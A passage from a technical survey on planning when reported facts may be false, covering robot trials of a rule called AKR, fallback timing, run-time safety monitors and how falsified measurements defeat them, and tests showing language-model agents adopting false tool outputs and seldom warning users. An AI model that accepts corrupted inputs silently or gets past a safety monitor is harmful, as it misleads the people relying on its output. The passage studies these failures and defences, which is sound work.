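In 21,000 fast trials with correct observations, AKR executed no hazardous action, even when every record was false or every plan with an irreversible action was faulty. These trials met the conditions of the first theorem, so they tested whether the program implemented that theorem correctly. The K-replanner rule also executed no hazardous action, while the FF-Replan rule executed one in about 7% of trials.

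False records caused few of these hazards. Huang and colleagues replayed all 2,033 fast trials in which the FF-Replan rule had executed a hazardous action, including some with wrong observations. In 1,405 of them, nobody had checked the false precondition; in 616, the evidence had been inconclusive; and in only 12, the false value came from a record. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about acting on unchecked facts than about acting on false records.

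In the 58 full-system runs with AKR, the planner or the test protocol proposed 23 irreversible actions with unchecked preconditions. AKR withheld all of them, and none of the runs included a hazardous action. The FF-Replan rule executed all 21 such proposals in its 36 full-system runs, and eight were hazardous. In six of these, the robot handed over cargo at an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot couldn't retrieve it.

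To compare speeds, Huang and colleagues divided each run's time by that of the fastest successful run on the same mission. The comparison covers 27 runs under each rule:

| Rule | Median time ratio | Median mission time | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKR | 1.10 | 991 s | 25 of 27 |
| K-replanner | 1.50 | 1,098 s | 25 of 27 |
| FF-Replan | 1.13 | 801 s | 24 of 27 |

AKR and the K-replanner rule spent the same time on observations before irreversible actions, about 40 seconds in total over the 27 runs. The K-replanner rule also checked facts before reversible actions, which took only 69 seconds more but required many extra movements.

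Checking everything could also leave the robot stuck. Reading a serial plate requires an empty gripper, but under the K-replanner rule the robot could not put an item down until it knew the shelf was free. Under this rule, the robot ran out of planning attempts in 328 of the fast trials with correct observations, almost always while it was unsure what it was holding. AKR avoids this because putting an item on a shelf is reversible.

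AKR treats reversible actions optimistically, which sometimes makes a later check slow. In one delivery, the robot picked up the cargo before AKR requested a plate reading that needed an empty gripper. The reading took 5.7 seconds, but putting the cargo down and picking it up again took about eight minutes. The median time for that mission was 1,177 seconds under AKR and 412 seconds under the FF-Replan rule.

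AKR completed 20 of 21 runs on missions with unexpected problems, including three runs in which a second fault followed the first. Two systems of pre-written procedures completed none of these missions. After engineers diagnosed the problems and revised the procedures, one system completed four of the six missions with a single problem and the other completed all six. On routine deliveries, the original procedures were more than twice as fast as AKR. They also completed both missions with wrong inventory records, because they already included a search by serial number. AKR completed five of six runs on those missions. Writing a check into the procedure works well when someone has foreseen the records error.

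The test favours AKR in two ways. First, the mission clock stopped while the language model was working. Planner calls took a median of 744 seconds per AKR run, so if the clock had kept running, some requests to Earth would probably have missed their deadlines. Second, the test's definition of "reversible" assumes that actions work as intended. The robot dropped items in 10 of 196 pick-and-place actions, and in five AKR runs an item ended up where the robot could not recover it. Canonaco and colleagues' definition requires a way back from every possible outcome, which would exclude an action that might drop an item beyond reach.

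### Results when observations were wrong

The first theorem does not apply when observations are wrong, so these trials are the most important test of AKR for a system with compromised information. Huang and colleagues reversed each observed value with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and kept the records and the planner free of injected errors:

| Chance that an observed value is wrong | Trials with a hazardous action under AKR |
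|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 0 of 5,000 |
| 5% | 2 of 1,000 |
| 10% | 4 of 1,000 |

In the full-system runs, 40 of 5,537 observed values (0.72%) were wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that this is well below the 2% error rate at which AKR still had no hazardous actions, but the results do not establish that 2% is safe. If the risk is proportional to the error rate, the six hazardous trials imply about 0.8 hazardous trials per 1,000 at an error rate of 2%, so 1,000 trials would show none about 45% of the time. On the same assumption, an error rate of 0.72% would mean about one hazardous mission in 3,500. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six events.

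The risk is low partly because few observations concern the precondition of an irreversible action. But an attacker might be able to make the robot hand over cargo at an occupied stand by falsifying only the reading that shows whether the stand is free.

A false telemetry value could make AKR treat an irreversible action as reversible. Removing a module is irreversible only if the unit is live, and AKR relies on telemetry to determine whether it is. If telemetry wrongly shows a live unit as switched off, AKR will allow the removal without asking Earth.

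Average error rates also hide differences between sensors. Plate readings were wrong 0.57% of the time, but readings of whether the gripper held something were wrong 4.7% (3 of 64). A second reading before an irreversible action would help only if it came from an independent source. Huang and colleagues suggest using several camera views and separate hardware interlocks, and leave trials with correlated visual errors for future work.

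### When a hold is safe

A certified hold proves that the robot can't safely take the blocked action, but not that waiting is harmless. In three runs with an earlier deadline for contacting Earth, the robot had to send its request by 616.5 seconds. It did so in two runs and completed the repair. In the third, the planner did not propose the request until 723.5 seconds, and AKR stopped. Earth would not rise again for 13.4 days. The proof does not establish whether that hold was safe, because it does not cover what the power unit supplied or how long the outpost could manage without it.

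A hold may also be unnecessary, because AKR stops as soon as the planner proposes an irreversible action whose preconditions it can no longer check, even if a longer plan without that action exists. The safety theorem applies to any planner, but a poor planner can make the robot stop when it could have continued.

A hold is safe only if the situation doesn't become dangerous during the wait and the system's supplies last until help or new information arrives. If the system still has to reach its goal, a fallback must also remain available. The convoy can wait until hour 3 at the base but only until hour 2 at the junction, because getting back to the base, where the highway route starts, takes an hour. A truck halfway across the ford in a rising river can't safely wait.

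Waiting can be dangerous even when nothing else has gone wrong. In Drive, a benchmark problem that Yoon and colleagues used, a car must wait at red lights, and each wait carries a small chance of a fatal accident. If that chance were 1%, the total risk would be about 10% after 10 waits and 39% after 50. In another of their problems, packets arrive faster than the system can process them, and an overflowing queue may be fatal. A system that stopped whenever it doubted its information would make an overflow more likely.

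The choice is then between the risk of acting on a doubtful fact and the risk of waiting to check it. If acting carries a 5% risk of disaster and each minute of waiting carries 1%, a two-minute check is worthwhile but a ten-minute one is not. AKR does not make this comparison, since it requires the check however long it takes. A designer could add the comparison by treating a hold as an action with its own preconditions, such as enough battery charge to last until Earth rises. The planner would then have to verify that the robot could safely wait before using a hold as its fallback.

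## When to switch to the fallback

Every fallback has a latest starting time. From the junction, the convoy needs an hour to return to base and 6 hours for the highway. With a deadline of $D$ hours, it must therefore leave the junction by hour

$$D - (1 + 6) = D - 7,$$

which is hour 2 when $D$ is 9. A half-hour inspection must start by hour $D - 7.5$ if the convoy wants to keep the highway open while it waits for the result. The ford takes only 3 hours, so the convoy can start across it as late as hour $D - 3$, or hour 6.

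The drive to the junction takes an hour and adds another to the way back, so it cuts the convoy's spare time from 3 hours to 1.

With a deadline of 8.5 hours, the convoy must leave the junction by hour 1.5, so it has time for only one inspection. It should inspect the bridge and, if the bridge is down, return at once and arrive exactly on the deadline. If the errors are independent, the tighter deadline raises the mean time from 3.24 to 3.7 hours. If the convoy also inspected the river and found it high, it would arrive half an hour late, which would happen 6% of the time with independent errors and 20% with a single fault. A deadline of 8 hours leaves no time for any inspection. With a shorter deadline, a convoy that drives to the junction can no longer take the highway and arrive on time.

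### Switching needlessly and switching too late

A trigger is the observable condition that makes the convoy abandon the primary plan. It can fire when the primary plan would have worked, or fail to fire while the fallback is still available. Making the trigger more sensitive reduces late or missed switches but increases unnecessary ones.

Suppose the convoy has no time to inspect the bridge but receives an alarm from a sensor on it. The bridge is down 20% of the time. A needless switch to the highway costs 6 hours, since the journey from the junction takes 7 hours instead of 1. Driving onto a fallen bridge costs the equivalent of 50 hours. The table compares two settings of the alarm:

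| Setting | Alarm if bridge is down | Alarm if bridge is intact | Expected cost of needless switches | Expected cost of missed switches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 30% | 0.8 × 0.3 × 6 = 1.44 h | 0.2 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.5 h | 1.94 h |
| Less sensitive | 70% | 5% | 0.8 × 0.05 × 6 = 0.24 h | 0.2 × 0.3 × 50 = 3 h | 3.24 h |

The sensitive setting is better whenever missing a switch wastes more than 24 hours. But if the bridge were down only 2% of the time, the totals would be about 1.8 hours for the sensitive setting and 0.6 hours for the other. The best setting therefore depends on how often the bridge report is false, and an attacker can change that rate.

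*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) gives guarantees on the rates of false alarms and missed attacks for certain classes of attacker. Guarantees on missed attacks are rare, according to the paper. Even a detector that made neither error would not help the planner switch to the fallback if its alarm came after the fallback had expired.

### Which discrepancies matter

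A discrepancy is a difference between the state a plan assumes and the state the planner now observes. Most discrepancies don't affect the plan. In *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains*, Fritz and McIlraith (2012) find those that do by regression, working backwards from the goal to find what must be true now for the plan to succeed.

The bridge route gets the convoy to the hospital only if the convoy is at the junction and the bridge is intact. For both to be true after the drive to the junction, the convoy must start at the base and the bridge must be intact. Neither condition involves the river, so a new river report can't invalidate the primary plan.

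Fritz and McIlraith want the best plan, not just one that still works, so their program also stores the conditions and costs of the alternatives it considered. An index links each fact to the formulas that contain it, so when a fact changes, the program re-evaluates only those formulas. In their example, a soccer robot plans to turn and then drive the ball to the goal. This plan works if the ball is within 10 cm, so the robot can ignore the change if the ball rolls closer, but must approach it again first if it rolls too far away.

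On one test problem, this method was on average about 11 times as fast as replanning from scratch when it had to search further, and about 34 times as fast when it did not. Speed matters because the world keeps changing during the repair. If planning takes 10 seconds and the first repair takes 8, fewer things change during the repair than during planning, so the next repair should be shorter, and so on until the plan is up to date. Replanning from scratch usually takes as long for a small change as for a large one, so its plan may never be up to date.

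Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, use causal links, which record that one action produces a fact that a later action needs. Their robot plans to collect two objects from different rooms. If somebody hands it the second object early, the program deletes the step for grasping it and the steps that only prepared for that grasp, including the trip to the second room. The causal links also determine which facts the robot monitors. But if a false reading showed that the robot already held the second object, the program would delete the same steps and the robot would finish without the object.

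A planner with a fallback needs to apply these methods to both plans. The river does not matter to the convoy's primary plan, but it does matter to the ford. Suppose the convoy is at the junction at hour 1, with a 9-hour deadline and two favourable reports, and receives one of these messages:

| Message | What it affects | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Another road, not in any plan, is closed | nothing | continue |
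| The river is high | one fallback | inspect the bridge and, if it is down, return to base at once |
| The highway is closed | the last fallback | inspect the bridge, and the river if necessary, with no need to turn back by hour 2 |
| The bridge is down | the primary plan | inspect the river, then take the ford or return |
| The reports came from a compromised channel | every fact from that channel | treat both crossings as unknown and inspect them |

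Replanning is an option only if the planner can finish before the fallback expires. If it needs half an hour and the convoy must leave within 15 minutes, the convoy should switch to the fallback first and look for a better plan on the way.

*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) points out that replanning and plan repair also fail repeatedly if the planner's model of the world is wrong. Their system compares the expected course of a simulated mission with the observed one. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system adjusts values in the model until predictions and observations agree better. It makes this comparison after each mission, so it can improve the next plan but can't trigger a fallback during the current mission. Falsified observations could also make it replace correct values in the model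 with wrong ones.

### CIRCA: looking for states outside the plan

CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture from the 1990s, has a planner and a separate real-time program that repeatedly runs a list of tests, each paired with an action. If a process could lead to disaster, the planner schedules an action to prevent the disaster in time. When the actions don't all fit in the schedule, the planner stops preparing for the least likely states.

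Atkins and Durfee (1997), in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, argue that a system notices unexpected states only if it has scheduled tests for them. They add tests for three kinds of state:

- Safe states from which the current plan can't reach the goal. Another plan might, so these "deadend" states need not be dead ends in the usual sense.
- States that the planner removed from consideration because they were unlikely.
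- States that the planner thought unreachable but that lead directly to failure.

A test that listed every such state would take too long to run in flight, so CIRCA uses a machine-learning algorithm to find a small set of sensor checks that distinguishes these states from those in the plan. When a test detects one of these states, the planner works out every state the aircraft could reach during replanning and makes a new plan that covers them all.

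Atkins and Durfee ran seven flight simulations in which the landing gear retracted just after the aircraft began its final approach. In the two runs without the new tests, the aircraft crashed. In two others, the tests detected the problem but CIRCA had no action for lowering the gear. One aircraft circled until it ran out of fuel, and the other landed only because the gear happened to lock into place. In the remaining three, CIRCA could lower the gear, and the aircraft circled once and landed safely.

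These results assume that the gear sensor is right. If it wrongly showed the gear as down, no test would fire and the aircraft would land on its belly, as it did in one of the runs without tests. If it wrongly showed the gear as up, the aircraft would circle needlessly and use fuel. CIRCA also assumes that its list of ways to fail is complete. It prepares the tests in advance but plans the response only after one fires, so replanning must finish before disaster strikes. Atkins and Durfee ensured this in their examples by giving the aircraft enough altitude and distance from the runway.

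### HAMMER: preparing the response as well

HAMMER, the Highly Autonomous Mission Manager for Event Response, uses CIRCA to prepare responses before a satellite needs them. Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues describe two planners in *Embedding planning technology into satellite systems*. The first makes a nominal plan for taking and sending images. The second turns that plan into rules that also respond to threats. It uses model checking, an automatic search through every state the model allows, to prove that the rules prevent failure.

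In one example, strong solar radiation can damage a satellite's camera after 2 time units if the shutter is open. Closing the shutter takes up to 1 unit, so the satellite must start closing it within 1 unit of the radiation's arrival. No one has to write a rule for this, because the planner derives it from the descriptions of the threat and the action. The planner also keeps the camera on and pointed at the target, so that the satellite can resume taking images if the radiation ends. When Kortenkamp and colleagues defined a missed image as a failure, the planner reported that no safe plan existed, because radiation could begin at any time.

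The switch relies on a report of radiation, and HAMMER leaves threat detection to other systems. If a detector took 1.5 units to raise the alarm, the shutter could close at 2.5 units, too late to prevent damage. The proof would still be valid for the model, in which the rules can apply as soon as the threat begins. A false report of radiation would keep the shutter closed, and an attacker who could keep sending false reports could stop the satellite from taking any images.

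In the demonstration, the satellite's rules responded in time whenever a user started the radiation. But the simulation was simple, and the team copied the nominal plan into the second planner by hand.

### Fail-safe trajectories: checking the fallback first

A road vehicle may have only a fraction of a second to respond. Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectory planning allows a manoeuvre only if the vehicle can follow it with a verified safe continuation, such as braking to a stop. The vehicle switches to that continuation if the planner can't verify another manoeuvre in time.

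Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. It plans in half-second steps and covers 10 m in each. With 60 m of clear road, it can continue for two steps, but it must then brake because it has only the 40 m it needs to stop.

The check relies on the measured distance to the obstacle. If the true distance is 45 m but the sensors show 60 m, the car begins to brake with 25 m left and hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The car has a fallback at every step, but the false distance makes both the manoeuvre and the fallback look safe. A planner can allow for this by subtracting the largest likely sensor error from every measured distance, but that does not cover an obstacle the sensors miss.

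A vehicle can also avoid collisions but fail to complete its journey. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that methods for checking trajectories and fallbacks focus on local safety. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's budget to finish the mission. A local check would let the convoy wait safely at the junction until hour 3, but a mission check would reject waiting past hour 2 unless another crossing was known to be open.

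### Run-time assurance: handing over control

Run-time assurance, also known as the Simplex architecture, lets engineers use a controller that they cannot verify, such as a neural network. In the basic arrangement, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it, an unverified controller with good performance normally runs the system, and a monitor hands control to a simple, verified one when the system approaches an unsafe region. Using a different design for the backup avoids the weakness of identical copies, which can all fail for the same reason.

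The monitor must switch well before the system becomes unsafe. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) distinguishes three nested sets of states. The system is acceptable anywhere in the safe set. The fallback can bring the system back from any state in the recoverable set without letting it leave the safe set. The monitor leaves the unverified controller in charge only within the trigger set, the smallest of the three.

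For example, suppose a load becomes unsafe above 1 and grows by half at each step, and the fallback can reduce it by 0.3 per step. Below 0.6, the fallback brings the load down. From 0.7, the load rises to 0.75, 0.83, 0.94 and then 1.11 even with the fallback running, so switching when the load is close to 1 is too late. If the unverified controller can add 0.1 between checks, the monitor must switch whenever the load exceeds one third, because $1.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 = 0.6$.

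A better fallback can recover from more states, so the unverified controller can run for longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a monitor that chooses among several verified controllers. In simulation and on hardware, the system kept a path-following robot safe despite injected faults. Its decisions took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than 10% of the time between control commands. The tests did not include falsified sensor data.

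### When the monitor's own data are false

The usual guarantees assume that the monitor has accurate information about the system's state. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) limits a guarantee for one common type of safety filter to cases where the state is fully known and the model is correct. Al-Eryani uses a model of a mobile network, in which load spreads between neighbouring cells, to examine what happens if an attacker falsifies the measurements. Some measurements come from phones, which an attacker may control, and others from counters inside the base stations.

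Without measurement noise, the monitor needs the same redundancy as secure state estimation. If the attacker controls $q$ channels, the channels left after removing any $2q$ must still determine the state. If they do not, and the unverified controller can push the system into the states that the attacker can hide, no monitor can both guarantee safety and leave that controller in charge until the system leaves the trigger set. With noise, this redundancy is still necessary but no longer rules out every failure.

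The monitor can often tolerate more false channels than this suggests, because it only has to determine whether the system is safe. In a ring of six cells with eight measurement channels, it could tolerate one false channel if it had to determine the load in every cell, two if safety depended on one cell, and three if safety depended on the total load. In a separate comparison, adding a third trusted counter raised the limit from two false channels to six, because the trusted counters alone could then determine the state. Two neighbouring counters worked better than two on opposite sides of the ring, so spreading sensors out is not always best.

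Al-Eryani also ran five monitors against the same simulated attack, without noise. The safe limit was 1:

| Monitor's rule | Largest load | Switched to fallback | Left the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept one plausible state, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | never | step 16 |
| Use the best overall fit to the measurements | 0.770 | step 14 | no |
| Switch whenever the measurements don't settle the state | 0.228 | step 5 | no |
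| Switch if any plausible state is outside the trigger set | 0.580 | step 13 | no |
| Same rule, but without allowing for the age of the measurements | 18.5 | step 18 | step 16 |

The last monitor used the right set of states, but the set was several steps out of date, so the monitor switched two steps after the system had become unsafe. The best-fit monitor kept the system safe in this attack but has no guarantee against others. Considering every plausible state protects the system without switching at the first sign of doubt. But an attacker who can push the system to the edge of the trigger set can force a switch at any time, which may be all the attacker wants if the fallback provides a poorer service.

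Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measures how much independent evidence helps. In a simulated power grid, a safety gate decides whether solar installations may export more power. Its fallback is to refuse the request and refer it to an operator. When the gate used the same falsified data as the program making the request, it approved 95% of unsafe requests, even with a standard test for bad readings. Asking the compromised source again reduced this only to 94%.

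A gate that also checked voltages with independent meters and tested the grid's response to part of the change approved 3.1% of unsafe requests. It rejected 22% of safe requests, though Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit, where mistakes are most likely. Attacks adapted to this gate at first got 87% of unsafe requests through, because its prediction of the voltage rise still relied on data from the compromised source. After Xia based the prediction on the operator's commands instead, adapted attacks got 20% of them through.

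Without independent evidence, making the gate stricter worked poorly. With a safety margin of 1%, it rejected every safe request and still approved 22% of the unsafe ones. When the gate had independent readings, using them to check the voltage limit directly let through 8% of unsafe requests. Combining them with the suspect data in a new estimate of the grid's state let through 32% at a similar rate of needless rejection, because the false readings still influenced the estimate.

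The meters were less useful when the grid's records listed an installation on the wrong electrical phase. The gate with independent evidence then approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the meters were labelled with the same wrong phases.

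## Learned planners and language models

A classical planner has a list of the facts that each action requires. If a report that a bridge is open becomes doubtful, the planner can find the steps that use the bridge and add an inspection or a fallback. Planners that learn from data usually have no such list. A learned policy, typically a neural network, takes an observation and returns an action, while a language model returns a plan as text. Either can act on a false report without recording which fact the action depended on.

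### When an opponent controls what a policy observes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, it has states, actions, rewards $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which gives later rewards less weight. It adds a set $B(s)$ for each state $s$, containing every observation that an opponent may show the policy when the true state is $s$. The policy $\pi$ chooses an action based on the observation, but the result of the action depends on $s$.

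$B(s)$ usually contains states close to the true one, such as positions within the error of a GPS receiver. A POMDP can also represent wrong observations, but it gives them fixed probabilities, whereas this opponent always picks the most harmful one. The problem also differs from a robust Markov decision process, where, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) explains, the worst case concerns how the world responds to actions.

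The value of a fixed policy against the strongest opponent satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')].$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the right value if the opponent's choice depends only on the current state and never changes. Finding the best policy is harder, because sometimes no policy that uses only the current observation is best in every state.

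Suppose a convoy is at a junction and an opponent can report the bridge as intact or down, regardless of its actual state. Crossing an intact bridge takes 1 hour, turning back to take the highway takes 7 hours, and driving onto a fallen bridge counts as 50 hours.

| Policy | Cost if bridge is intact | Cost if bridge is down |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the report | 7 h | 50 h |
| Always take the bridge | 1 h | 50 h |
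| Always take the highway | 7 h | 7 h |
| Choose at random, half and half | 4 h | 28.5 h |

Following the report gives the worst result in both states against this opponent, though it would be ideal if the report were true. No policy takes both 1 hour in the first state and 7 hours in the second. The random policy is a compromise, and Zhang and colleagues also prove that no fixed choice is at least as good in both states. A planner that knows how likely each state is can choose the policy with the lowest average time. If the bridge is down 20% of the time, that policy is to take the highway, which averages 7 hours, compared with 10.8 for the bridge.

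Zhang and colleagues also limit how much an opponent can cost a policy. The loss is at most

$$\alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max |R|.$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the most that a false observation can change the probability of any set of actions. The limit is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no two policies can differ by more than 200 times that reward. The limit is therefore informative only if $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is less than about 0.01.

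Its main use is in training, where Zhang and colleagues penalize a policy for changing its actions when the observation moves within $B(s)$. This makes sense for a river gauge that is wrong by a few centimetres, but less so for a true-or-false fact, since a policy that acts the same way on "intact" and "down" is ignoring the report. To do better, the convoy needs evidence from a source the opponent doesn't control.

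### Training policies to withstand false observations

The penalty improved robustness to strong attacks in tests on ten environments, from Atari games to continuous control. Simply training a policy on falsified observations had worked poorly. Zhang and colleagues report that in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an earlier method of this kind raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5.

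According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), methods that rely on smoothness were not robust enough against stronger attacks. Another approach is to alternate between training the policy and training an opponent, so that the policy faces attacks designed for it, but this is difficult when observations are large, as in Atari games. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) aims to guarantee a minimum level of performance against any opponent within the set bound.

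A defence against one kind of change may not work against another. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, study attacks that alter the environment itself and conclude that existing robust methods may not be suitable. A policy that can cope with a false river reading may therefore be unprepared for an actual rise in the river. Their method first trains the policy on correct examples, to prevent catastrophic failures, and then trains it under attack.

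All these methods try to make one policy work despite false observations, much as a conformant plan works in every possible state, and none prepares a fallback. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system that comes closer to having one, in which a master agent detects an opponent and switches among several policies. There seems to be no direct test of whether a learned policy can switch to a course of action that doesn't rely on the falsified fact.

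### Language models can now produce valid plans

Early language models failed at even simple planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested newer models on 360 new problems from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model received a formal description of the actions, the starting state and the goal, and could not use tools. The program VAL checked every plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

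A second version of the test replaced all meaningful names with random strings. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but a language model can no longer use what it has learned about trucks or blocks.

| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
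| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Some problems were large, with up to 477 blocks to stack, and some valid plans had more than 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in a domain about tightening nuts with spanners, but only 16 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Its reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight domains despite the random names, so earlier exposure may have helped there. On the other four, it lost only seven problems in total. The language models used far more computing power than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core.

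These results show that the best models can find a plan when the description is complete and correct. They do not cover false descriptions, and there seems to be no comparable test of whether frontier models can write valid contingent or K-resilient plans.

### Noticing that a reported fact is false

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models false results from three kinds of tool. In one test, the models answered factual questions using web search results that contained a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. In another, they summarized documents using reports from a second language model, each of which contained a false claim. In the third, they did arithmetic with a program whose output was wrong by 1% to 100%, sometimes with the sign reversed as well.

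The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer. Adoption is not always a mistake, because the purpose of a search is to learn something new. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the override rate, the adoption rate on questions the model answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
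| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic program | 35.5% | 33.5% |

All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a false search result. Even when the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, models adopted it 12.6% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted plausible false search results in roughly half of runs on a smaller set of questions.

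A model can mention a conflict in its reasoning without changing its answer. When two Qwen models gave the false result in the arithmetic runs, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% to 96% of the time and the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of answers with false content included a warning to the user. A fallback triggered only when the model reports a problem would therefore miss most of these cases.

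Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced average adoption only from 75% to 70% for search and from 40% to 30% for arithmetic, with almost no loss of accuracy when results were correct. The effect may be small partly because a repeated calculation goes through the same faulty program. Labelling search results as having low reliability also reduced adoption only to 70%.

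*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on longer tasks in professional services and office software. It changed one input at a time: the user's request, the written procedure, information carried over from earlier, or the description of a tool. Each change removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, but always left a valid way to complete the task. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks. On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the highest score with unchanged inputs, fell from 88.0 to 47.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6. Each set had only 25 tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

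Xu and colleagues then read the full records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task that it had completed with correct inputs. The model expressed no doubt in 27 of the runs, and in none did it suggest that someone had altered its inputs. The most common first error, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps. The sample includes only failures from one model, so it can't establish how often models in general detect false inputs.

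The difference from the Qwen results probably comes from what each model could check. A model can redo a sum, but it can't work out from its training whether a particular procedure is current or a bridge is standing. To check such facts, it must find a contradiction between sources or look for new evidence.

On the software tasks, the models' performance fell most when information was missing from the user's request, not when inputs were false. A planner with a belief state automatically treats a missing value as unknown, but a language model has to recognize the gap and ask about it, and it may guess instead.

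### Planning from documents that disagree

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 language models analyse a situation before making a plan. Each of ten fictional military crises came with 10 to 12 documents, including some unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another model graded the results. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements.

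For 16 of the models together, the pass rate was 58% when a document stated the answer and 33% when the model had to infer it. Several of the weaker areas matter for fallback planning:

| Part of the analysis | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Constraints on the operation | 72% |
| Assumptions the plan depends on | 42% |
| Points where the commander must decide | 38% |
| Information the commander needs before deciding | 31% |

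If an analysis omits an assumption, the planner has no basis for preparing a fallback in case that assumption is false. At least 60% of the missed requirements were omissions, which are harder to spot than wrong statements.

In the part that lists known facts, the models made 44% of the mistakes that the experts had flagged as possible, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. This rate is uncertain because, in a check against four human planners, the grading model marked a flagged mistake in 19 of 42 judgments, while a majority of the planners did so in only 7. Some of the items were confusingly worded, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected 13 of them before the main test. The planners did not write analyses, so there is no human score for comparison.

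### Finding a route that avoids the false fact

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested whether language models could find an alternative when their first plan failed. Each of 830 database questions had at least two solutions that used different functions from a library of 4,450. The test disabled the first relevant function the model called and returned an error message. Models of that time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had significant difficulty finding another solution, even though the error message indicated that the first function was unavailable.

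A false fact usually comes with no such message. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, compared the two cases on 400 tasks with nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A tool either reported an error or returned a value in the right format but with the wrong content, such as a negative stock count. The fault either disappeared on a second attempt or was permanent. For a permanent fault, the model had to use another tool or, in the quarter of tasks with no alternative, stop. These are the average recovery rates when the instructions warned that tools might fail:

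| Fault | Disappears on retry | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong value, no message | 28% | 18% |

The warning helped some models considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71% of tasks when there were no faults. When a tool permanently returned wrong values, the model completed 9% without the warning and 34% with it. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in completing normal tasks but only 5 in recovering from faults.

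This is the closest test of the ability that a fallback planner needs, but the models looked for another route during execution and did not have to prepare one in advance. The test also never falsified two interchangeable tools at once, so a substitute was always sound. That might not hold if a single cause corrupted both tools. There seems to be no direct test of whether a language model can write, in advance, a fallback that does not depend on the same fact or source as its primary plan.

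Researchers also disagree about what counts as a fallback. Zhu and colleagues count stopping as a recovery when no other route exists. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) counts only actions the agent can carry out itself and that still advance the task. For example, if a hospital's registration system fails, taking the patient's name by voice counts, but waiting or calling for a person does not. Under this definition, a safe hold would score zero even when it was the right decision.

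### A model proposes and a program checks

A language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid, but a separate program can check them. For each step, the program tests whether the preconditions hold and applies the effects, then it tests whether the final state meets the goal. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL in this way and discarded any plan that failed, but VAL can't supply a valid plan in its place. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 problems unsolved, and VAL could not determine which of those had a solution.

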